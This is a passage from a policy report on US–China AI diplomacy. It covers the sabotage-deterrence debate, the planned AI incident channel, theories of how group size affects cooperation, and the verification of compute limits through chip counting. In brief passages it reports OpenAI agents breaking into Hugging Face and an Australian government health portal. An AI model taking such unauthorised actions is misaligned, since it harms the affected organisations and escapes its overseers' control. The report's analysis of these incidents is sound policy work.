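In their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a state could not see clearly how far its rival had got or be confident that sabotage would stop it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation expressed similar doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). The nuclear comparison is rather loose. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation would be terrible even if it came too late to prevent anything. No comparable event separates an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance, and engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. A government might act too late if it waited until it was sure,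 or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion.

The threat of sabotage would also fall mainly on whichever country was closer to dominance, currently the United States. If MAIM worked, the United States would be in more danger as its lead grew, and it could never use that lead to win. It can therefore both stay ahead and rely on mutual sabotage only while its lead is modest.

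Sabotage would also make it harder to cooperate on emergencies. A speech published by CISS, a security studies institute at Tsinghua University, warns that rivals could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, which is a good reason to have a channel for explaining accidents. But a covert saboteur wants the victim to believe the damage was an accident. A government that had just sabotaged its rival would have to lie over the channel or stay silent, and if the rival found out, it would have little reason to believe the next message.

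### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to a history of the talks by Fudan University in Shanghai. The first session was in Geneva in May 2024. An official from the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American delegation, while the Chinese team came from the foreign ministry department that handles North America. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, and attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

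Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described it differently. Guo Jiakun, for China, talked broadly about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, for the United States, talked about a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would be about limiting risks.

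Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American delegation. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI in September during trade consultations in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Putting Bessent in charge gives the talks a senior official with direct access to Trump, but it also ties them to trade, so a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt them.

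Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published lists of results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same two items but calls the technology AI. Beijing said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but it did not adopt that wording. Outside the eight outcomes, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

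On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the US and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

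Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule covers only some chips, but based on ChinaTalk's estimate of how much computing power Chinese users rent abroad, it could affect up to about a third of China's total. It may therefore matter more to Chinese developers than anything the dialogue has produced. Bessent's department helped draft the rule, so China was negotiating about shared risks with an official who was also helping to restrict its access to chips.

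Beijing could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details and no date for negotiating them. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

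Bessent's account of the understanding on military AI is also unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not launch *major* operations on its own. Only the first statement clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Xi's public remark about human control did not mention armed forces.

It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. The two presidents discussed AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But the Chinese readout mentions no session between AI officials and no exchange of testing practices, and the US government had not published its own account when the summit ended. The leaders may have regarded their conversation as the exchange, but no working session of the kind Bessent described has been confirmed.

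Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include the guardrails. Neither has said publicly what they will try to settle on AI in Miami.

### What the incident channel leaves open

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the two governments have not explained how it will work. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says that the White House gave no start date and that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre*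 (2026) says that in earlier talks the two sides discussed notifying each other about incidents that reached the level of national security. That could be a useful threshold, but governments differ widely in what they count as national security.

Several analysts told VOA which AI emergencies cooperation might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would start with AI agents that break into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

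| Open question | What the governments have announced | What analysts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "SI incidents" (US) or "AI-related incidents" (China) | Unauthorised access by an AI agent (Triolo); serious physical or economic harm (Chan) |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | No agency named | Dedicated technical staff in AI safety institutes or new regulators (Triolo); both leaders, if nuclear command is affected (Sisson) |
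| What must a warning contain? | Not specified | Enough to be useful, with protection for sensitive details (Triolo) |
| When does it start? | No date | None |

The choice of threshold would have mattered in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, their actions met Triolo's threshold, but under Chan's approach officials would first have had to decide whether the harm was serious enough. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. That breach might not have met either threshold, because it happened outside the United States and China. A channel between only those two countries is simpler to set up, but it would not have warned Australia either way.

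A warning can also come too late. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese bank, the American government could not have explained the attack to Beijing for about a week, however good the channel between them. Officials could still have used the channel to say that they had not ordered an attack and were investigating. That might be the most valuable message in a crisis, if the other side believed it.

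Each government would also have reasons not to report an accident. A government that reports one admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and it may reveal which software flaw the model exploited before anyone has fixed it. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that the first notice would give only the place, the time and the systems affected, and that technical details would follow later.

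### Whether this is the limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. He still considers the dialogue useful because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

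Others see the same results as a beginning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit", and Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for more. The Geneva talks partly support this view, since the understanding on nuclear weapons followed within six months. But the dialogue then lapsed, and Washington and Beijing did not agree on another until May 2026.

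Events since September support both views. In Shenzhen the two leaders apparently went further than before on military AI, and Trump promised guardrails that he had recently resisted. Neither change has produced a published text. The two countries now also disagree over the chip rule, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter export controls from January. Trump has only two years left in office, and the current talks depend heavily on his rapport with Xi.

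On the evidence so far, McGuire is probably right about anything that would affect the balance of power. In the two and a half years since Geneva, the two governments have announced no agreement to share chips, limit models or admit inspectors. He may be too pessimistic about measures that would put neither side at a disadvantage, such as rules on human control or prompt warnings of accidents. The incident channel is a good test because the governments could each name an office and agree on a start date without conceding anything on chips or models. If they have not done even that by the time their trade truce expires in January, McGuire may be right about emergencies as well.

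## Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

Much of the case for starting with the United States and China depends on the idea that two governments can agree more easily than many. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty gives only those two a vote at first. Political scientists and economists have studied the idea for decades, mostly for trade, arms and pollution, and only partly agree with it. Two parties can negotiate more quickly and punish cheating more easily, but two rivals have the strongest reasons to resent each other's gains.

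### Talking, watching and retaliating

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, explains how the number of states involved affects cooperation when no government stands above them. Each additional party has interests that the others must learn about and take into account. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to find terms both could accept, and they did so under severe pressure. In 1914, the European powers would first have had to work out whose interests mattered, and then find an agreement that suited all of them.

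A larger group is also more likely to include a bad partner. Oye's examples are a government that cares little about the future, one that is too weak at home to respond to others, and one that can't tell whether others are cheating. Even careful governments may have more trouble assigning blame in a larger group. If an illegal model appeared under a US–Chinese halt and no outsider could have trained it, the innocent government would know that the other was responsible, but under a ten-member halt it would have nine suspects.

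Retaliation also gets harder with more parties. Many problems of cooperation resemble the *prisoners' dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Two players who meet repeatedly can still cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work Oye draws on, showed that a player can do well with "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Between two states, tit for tat punishes only the cheater. But if one of 20 states cheated and another resumed dangerous training to punish it, that would also endanger the 18 that had complied, and they might then resume training as well.

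In the concluding essay of the same collection, Axelrod and Robert Keohane suggest that international institutions can make reciprocity work better. Oye gives the example of CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries controlled exports to the Soviet Union. Its members agreed on a list of prohibited goods, so they knew which sales counted as cheating and did not have to retaliate over the rest. A list of restricted chips could do the same for AI. But states have to cooperate to create an institution, so this is hardest to do when cooperation is already difficult.

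The advantage of having only two parties also depends on both governments expecting the future to matter, because otherwise the threat of later retaliation won't deter them. If a country could use a secret lead in AI to win outright, it would never face that retaliation. Oye also expects leaders in their final term to care less about future rounds, which would apply to Trump.

Neither the United States nor China is really a single player. Oye notes that arms suppliers tend to resist canceling a weapon even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's actions. AI developers might resist a limit on training in the same way, so an American president negotiating with China would also have to negotiate with developers at home.

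### What simple arithmetic leaves out

The number of pairs of states grows much faster than the number of states. Two states form one pair, ten form 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528. Negotiators don't hold separate talks for each pair, but a dispute between any two states may affect the main talks.

If each state has a 0.9 probability of accepting a proposed text, whatever the others do, two states will both accept it 81% of the time and ten will all accept it 35% of the time. For 193 states, the chance is about one in 700 million. Some treaties include nearly every country, so this calculation must leave something out.

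The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, but they watch each other. If the United States and China both accepted a limit on AI training, many other states would become more willing to accept it, because they would be giving up less and would face pressure from both. The calculation also assumes that a single refusal prevents an agreement. Most large treaties take effect once a certain number of states have joined, and the others can join later or stay out. The table shows how much these two assumptions matter.

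| Who must accept | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Two states, both of them | 81% |
| Ten states, all of them, each deciding independently | 35% |
| Ten states, all of them, but eight accept with probability 0.99 once the two leading powers have | 75% |
| Ten states, any eight of them, each deciding independently | 93% |

An agreement that needs any eight of ten states is therefore more likely to succeed than one that needs both of two. This suggests that the rule for bringing an agreement into force matters at least as much as the number of governments negotiating it. However, the eight-of-ten rule helps little if the two states that refuse are the United States and China.

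When a party refuses a text, negotiators can also change it, often by weakening it. This is another disadvantage of having many parties. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* gives a small example from the 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. Unlike the previous year's, the joint declaration did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization. Analysts saw Washington's influence in the omission, even though Trump had left before the summit.

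### Who would pay for safety

The best-known argument for small groups comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) analyses *collective goods*, which are benefits that the members of a group cannot keep from one another. A reliable method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would be a collective good if its inventor published it.

Olson argues that a member would pay for such a good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeded the entire cost. This happens when *F*, the fraction of the benefit the member receives, is greater than *C*/*V*, where *C* is the cost of the good and *V* is its value to the whole group. Suppose the detection method costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to all the states together. With two equal states, each gets $50 billion of the benefit, so either would pay for it alone. With 20, each gets only $5 billion, so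 none would.

The result changes if the members are unequal. If one of the 20 states got 30% of the benefit, or $30 billion, it would pay the whole cost and the other 19 would get the method free. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thinks small groups with very unequal members are the most likely to provide themselves with a collective good, though usually too little of it. The paying member stops spending when another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of benefit, even if the others would still gain.

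The United States has most of the world's compute and several of its leading developers, so it would presumably gain a great deal from safer models. That gives it a reason to pay for safety research no matter how many countries benefit. Oliver and Marwell's *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) argues that a larger group may even need fewer contributors. Publishing a safety method for 193 countries costs little more than publishing it for two, and a larger group has more members who might care enough to pay.

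Olson's argument therefore provides little reason to limit safety research to two countries. A halt in training is different because one rich state cannot provide it for the rest; every state that could train a dangerous model has to hold back. Oye similarly argues that states can reduce the number of parties to a trade deal by offering access to only one partner, but that a single supplier can defeat an embargo by selling the forbidden technology.

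An agreement that relied on controlling the supply of new chips would need at least the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to take part. If each of the six accepted independently with a probability of 0.9, all of them would accept in 53% of cases. A halt between two powers is much less simple than it appears if the suppliers also have to agree.

### How large a group can enforce its rules

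Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models Olson's idea formally and finds that three countries can be too many for cooperation on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. The limit depends on whether the remaining members would carry out their threat to stop cooperating if one country left.

In the simplest version, each country that cooperates gives up *c* and provides a benefit *d* to every country, including itself. If *n* countries cooperate, each ends up with *dn* − *c*. If one leaves, the others can punish it by stopping too, but if they keep cooperating, each still gets *d*(*n* − 1) − *c*. If that amount is positive, carrying out the threat would hurt them, and the country that left can expect them not to. The threat is credible only if *d* is no greater than *c*/(*n* − 1), so no country can gain more than *c*/(*n* − 1) from an agreement that enforces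 itself in this way.

| Countries that must all cooperate | Largest net gain for each, as a share of its cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Just under 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 193 | 0.5% |

Worldwide cooperation can therefore enforce itself only when it leaves countries little better off than they would be without it. This is a strong argument for small groups, but, as Barrett acknowledges, it depends on treating all countries as identical. In AI they differ greatly. If China left an agreement to halt development, the United States would almost certainly stop complying, so its threat to do so would be credible even if 191 other states had signed. If Laos left, no other country would resume development, but Laos could do little damage. The difficult cases are countries such as France and Russia, which might eventually be able to build a dangerous model but may not seem threatening enough for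 the United States and China to abandon their agreement.

Members would need a way to punish those countries without harming themselves. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restrictions. The MIRI draft follows the Montreal approach and would deny chips to non-members. If France stayed out, it would still benefit from a safer world, but the suppliers could refuse to sell it chips.

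### Why rivalry is worst between two

Olson and Barrett assume that states care only about their own gains. Military rivals also care about *relative gains*, or how much they gain compared with each other. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) finds that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved.

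Suppose a state values an agreement by subtracting the other states' average gain from its own. The agreement gives it 3, gives its main rival 5 and gives everyone else nothing. With two states, the value is 3 − 5 = −2, so the state refuses even though it would gain in absolute terms. With three states, the others gain 2.5 on average and the value rises to 0.5. With eleven, the others gain 0.5 on average and the value is 2.5, close to the state's full gain of 3.

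| States | Own gain | Average gain of the others | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

On this reasoning, the United States and China are the pair least able to ignore each other's gains, and in a negotiation between them alone, each would see every concession it made as a gain for its rival. In a wider agreement, either might accept its rival gaining a little more, because it would also improve its own position relative to everyone else.

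Part of the effect comes from assuming that the other states gain nothing. If the nine extra states in the last row also gained 3 each, the average gain of the others would be 3.2 and the value would rise from −2 to −0.2, but the state would still refuse.

The more serious problem is that the example gives all the other states equal weight. A US government that worries mainly about China will not be reassured by Brazil gaining nothing. If the state gives its rival's gain a weight of *w* and the others gain nothing, the value is 3 − 5*w*, so it refuses whenever *w* is above 0.6, however many countries join. Bessent's view that China getting ahead is the biggest AI risk to the United States suggests a weight well above that.

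Other political scientists have questioned Snidal's result. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the arguments of realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power. Snidal responds with another proof, which he says does not need those assumptions. Mosher (2003) also thinks that claims about larger numbers of states depend on inaccurate assumptions. Snidal accepts that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest, as is clearly the case with AI. Adding states to a US–Chinese agreement would therefore probably do less to calm the rivalry than the simple example suggests.

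Snidal also argues that relative gains matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoners' dilemma. Limits on training resemble a prisoners' dilemma because each side might profit by cheating while the other complied. Warnings about escaped AI agents do not create the same problem, which may help explain why the two governments have agreed on an incident channel but not on limits.

### Starting small and adding members

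Governments might not have to fix the number of parties permanently. Climate negotiators faced the same question before the 2015 Paris conference, when a growing number of analysts wanted to replace or supplement the UN process with *minilateralism*, or cooperation in small groups (Falkner 2015). One suggested that a handful of "Climate Great Powers" could find bargains that were impossible in the full conference. Allen and Yuen (2026) list flexibility, speed and a stronger sense of common purpose among the advantages of such groups. The Paris conference did produce a nearly universal agreement, but only by letting each country set its own target.

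Paris illustrates the usual trade-off between *breadth* (how many states join) and *depth* (how much they have to do). George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that states can soften this trade-off by starting with the keenest members and admitting others in sequence. Suppose ten states each prefer a different limit, from 1 to 10, with 10 the strictest. If all ten negotiate together and the middle opinion wins, they will settle on 5 or 6. If the three strictest begin alone, they will settle on 9. They can then admit states that would rather accept strict rules than be left out, and the final limit may stay well above 6 as long as newcomers can't immediately vote to loosen it.

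This supports starting with a small group, but not with the United States and China. The method depends on founders who want deep cooperation, and neither country has shown much interest in strict limits. Under the MIRI draft, the less willing of the two could use its veto to keep the limit loose, even after other states joined. A group of more willing states could agree on stricter rules, but they would control few of the chips. Finding founders that are both willing and important enough may be the hardest problem in designing such a sequence.

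States can also divide their commitments into smaller steps. Oye notes that a buyer and seller who agree to trade a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion are less tempted to cheat if they split the deal into many payments and deliveries, because each delivery is worth less than the rest of the contract. Plan A's ceiling on AI models, which both countries would raise together in steps, has a similar advantage. A small group could begin with modest steps like these and use its record to attract others.

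Whether outsiders can join later may depend more on politics than on their conduct. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* finds that alignment with powerful members is the main predictor of who gets into international organisations. Rivals face more conditions and longer delays than allies. A US-led project would therefore tend to admit China late or on poor terms, even if its charter were open to everyone. Founders who wanted a wider agreement would do better to set the entry conditions before they knew who would apply.

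Oye adds that a small group usually harms the states it leaves out. Those states may try to undermine the group or enlarge it. In the 1930s, Britain responded to exclusive trade arrangements elsewhere by securing preferential access to its own empire and working against other countries' deals. A US–Chinese agreement that denied chips to everyone else could provoke similar efforts, starting with states that can afford to make their own chips.

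### What AI diplomacy has produced

Recent AI diplomacy has involved groups of almost every size. At the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised serious risks from frontier AI and promised further cooperation. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, backed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary like the earlier ones.

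The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore comply fully while racing to build a more powerful military model.

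The network of AI safety institutes is a smaller and more technical group. It began work in November 2024 with institutes from nine countries and the European Union, without China. The members have tested models together and compared methods, but none has authority over another country's developers.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence but does not tell governments what to do. All 193 UN members can take part in the dialogue, which first met in July 2026.

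In the same month, China formally launched its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi had promoted the idea at the 2025 APEC summit, saying it could set rules and make AI a public good for the world, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). No country had announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These add up to 28, so the 29th is probably China itself, which would also fit the 28 partners that Asia Times reported.

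Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote beneficial, safe and fair AI and uphold the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua reports specific duties for members, a means of enforcement or a date when the agreement takes effect. Apart from China, the countries they name have little of the world's AI compute. The organisation may help members get access to Chinese technology and training, but so far it gives China no new obligation that would reassure a rival.

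| Forum or agreement | Members | What they must do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing binding | None |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Nothing binding | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing binding | None |
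| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Open to states outside Europe; signed by the US, Britain and the EU | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports and meetings of the parties, no sanctions |
| Network of safety institutes (2024) | Initially nine countries and the EU, without China | Nothing binding; members test models together | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts; all 193 UN members | Nothing binding | None |
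| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 founding members | No specific duties reported | None reported |

Governments will probably keep nearly all of the promises in this table, but compliance is a poor measure of success. In earlier work that Barrett discusses, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. A state can hardly break a declaration that only commits it to recognising a risk. A better test is whether an agreement has led any government to stop or delay something it wanted to do, and it is hard to find an example in the table.

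### Washington's refusal

The United States has made clear that it will not accept global rules. When Xi proposed his organisation at the 2025 APEC summit, Reuters noted that Washington had already rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. But Washington did not reject every text about AI. APEC's leaders, with Bessent standing in for Trump, adopted an AI initiative at the summit, although its decisions were non-binding (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*).

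Trump stated the position himself at the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and said the United States would not allow anything that stifled "SI". He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed very careful management. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for open trade and technology, and that he and other Asian leaders have stressed that countries must share AI fairly and regulate it.

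The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. He therefore seems to object more to who makes the rules than to the rules themselves. In a deal between two countries, he can refuse anything he dislikes, and he doesn't have to accept the result of a vote by states with few chips and little military power. He had also met Xi and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen, so his preference for small groups includes groups of three.

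This reverses an older American position. The United States promoted multilateral institutions after 1945 partly because it believed that bilateral deals gave strong states too much leverage over weak ones, according to *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers* (Kahler 1992). Many governments could now make the same objection to a US–Chinese agreement on AI.

### Breadth against depth

Talks between the United States and China have produced no limits on training. If large numbers were the main obstacle to deep cooperation, the two countries should have achieved more on their own than larger groups have. Including the other 191 governments would certainly have slowed the talks, but leaving them out did not remove the rivalry between the two countries. This evidence fits Snidal's account better than the simple view that fewer parties make agreement easier.

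The right number also depends on the purpose. Two governments are enough for a hotline for explaining accidents, although others would benefit from warnings too. Safety research can be open to almost everyone, because a published method is just as useful when more countries have it. Limits on training require real commitments from the states with large amounts of compute and the states that supply the chips, so a serious agreement among six or ten governments would be more useful than another declaration signed by 80.

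Broad membership would still matter eventually, because countries outside a small agreement could catch up. The US government's refusal of global rules makes a universal treaty very unlikely while Trump is president, but it doesn't prevent him and Xi from writing an agreement that others can join. If the two governments ever publish a text of their joint guardrails, they could include a clause that lets any state join by accepting the same duties. The clause would require little of them at first, and it would let countries that supply chips join before their help was needed with anything harder.

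## Whether military rivals can verify an agreement

If Trump and Xi ever put their "joint guardrails" in writing, each government will want to know whether the other is complying. Inspections are the obvious way to check, but rivals have usually refused to admit inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their own country in a war.

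### Inspections that show too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches for it. The more the first state reveals, the more likely the second is to catch it cheating. If the first state reveals too little, cheating is worth the risk. But the second state also learns where to strike or which weapons to build, and if it learns enough, it gains more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than the first state can safely allow.

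If inspections revealed no militarily useful information, the two states in the model could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, either state would detect the other's violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. In this model, mistrust alone doesn't prevent arms control, because inspections can make up for it.

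Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the programmes had stopped would also have learned how to target him. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

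Britain refused inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop believing in British protection if inspectors revealed the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers were able to limit large warships because spies could watch a battleship being built without formal inspections, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

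These cases show that the trade-off can stop an agreement, but not how often it is the main obstacle. Governments may also refuse inspectors because they intend to cheat, or because they expect to win an arms race. Vaynman has since given more weight to politics. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), she now argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

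### Why general-purpose models are harder

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies to find out when the trade-off between verification and secrecy is worst. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals much that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

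| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements rely on spying or restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: close inspection, but it reveals little else | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and put AI in it. A model that plans deliveries may differ from one that plans air strikes only in its code and data, and a government that let inspectors read those might expose much of its armed forces and several of its leading companies. They expect controls on military AI to fail for this reason, even once people understand better what the technology can do.

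The argument is strongest against a ban on military AI. A limit on training avoids part of it, because the limit would apply to a hospital's model and an army's alike. Inspectors would only have to establish how much computing went into a model, not what the model is for, although the data centres would still hold many other secrets.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that nobody has an instrument for detecting that a model will behave dangerously. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off. AI researchers can examine a model's inner workings, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle an argument between experts, let alone between governments. This is a good reason to start with things inspectors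 can count, most obviously chips.

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written at MIRI and released more widely in June 2025, is the fullest survey of possible checks. In its proposal, each government would first declare its AI chips. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

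Inspections need no new technology and could start as soon as governments allowed them. Inspectors would learn how many chips each site had and, unavoidably, something about its layout and security. They would miss any chips that a government left off its declaration, and there could be many of these, since smugglers may have brought large numbers of chips into China.

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas developers can increasingly train one model across many smaller sites, which are harder to find than one large building.

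An agreement with a higher compute limit can tolerate more missing chips. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year. The table shows how many hidden chips it would take to exceed each of three possible limits within a year, and compares those numbers with ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China.

| Limit on one training run | Hidden H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Share of China's estimated stock |
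|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 63 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 6,300 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁷ operations | about 63,000 | 2% |

Sixty-three chips would fit in eight standard servers, and no national count is likely to be accurate to a few thousandths of a percent, so a strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. Verifying compliance with MIRI's draft, which sets its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, would require detecting the people and the research as well as the chips.

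New chips could report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, which would time the chips' replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip could seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it couldn't seem closer than it is. This check reveals only roughly where a chip is, so it is less intrusive than a visit.

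Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would need better protection against tampering first. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in. The software could help an honest cloud company notice a theft, but a government that wanted to hide chips would not install it.

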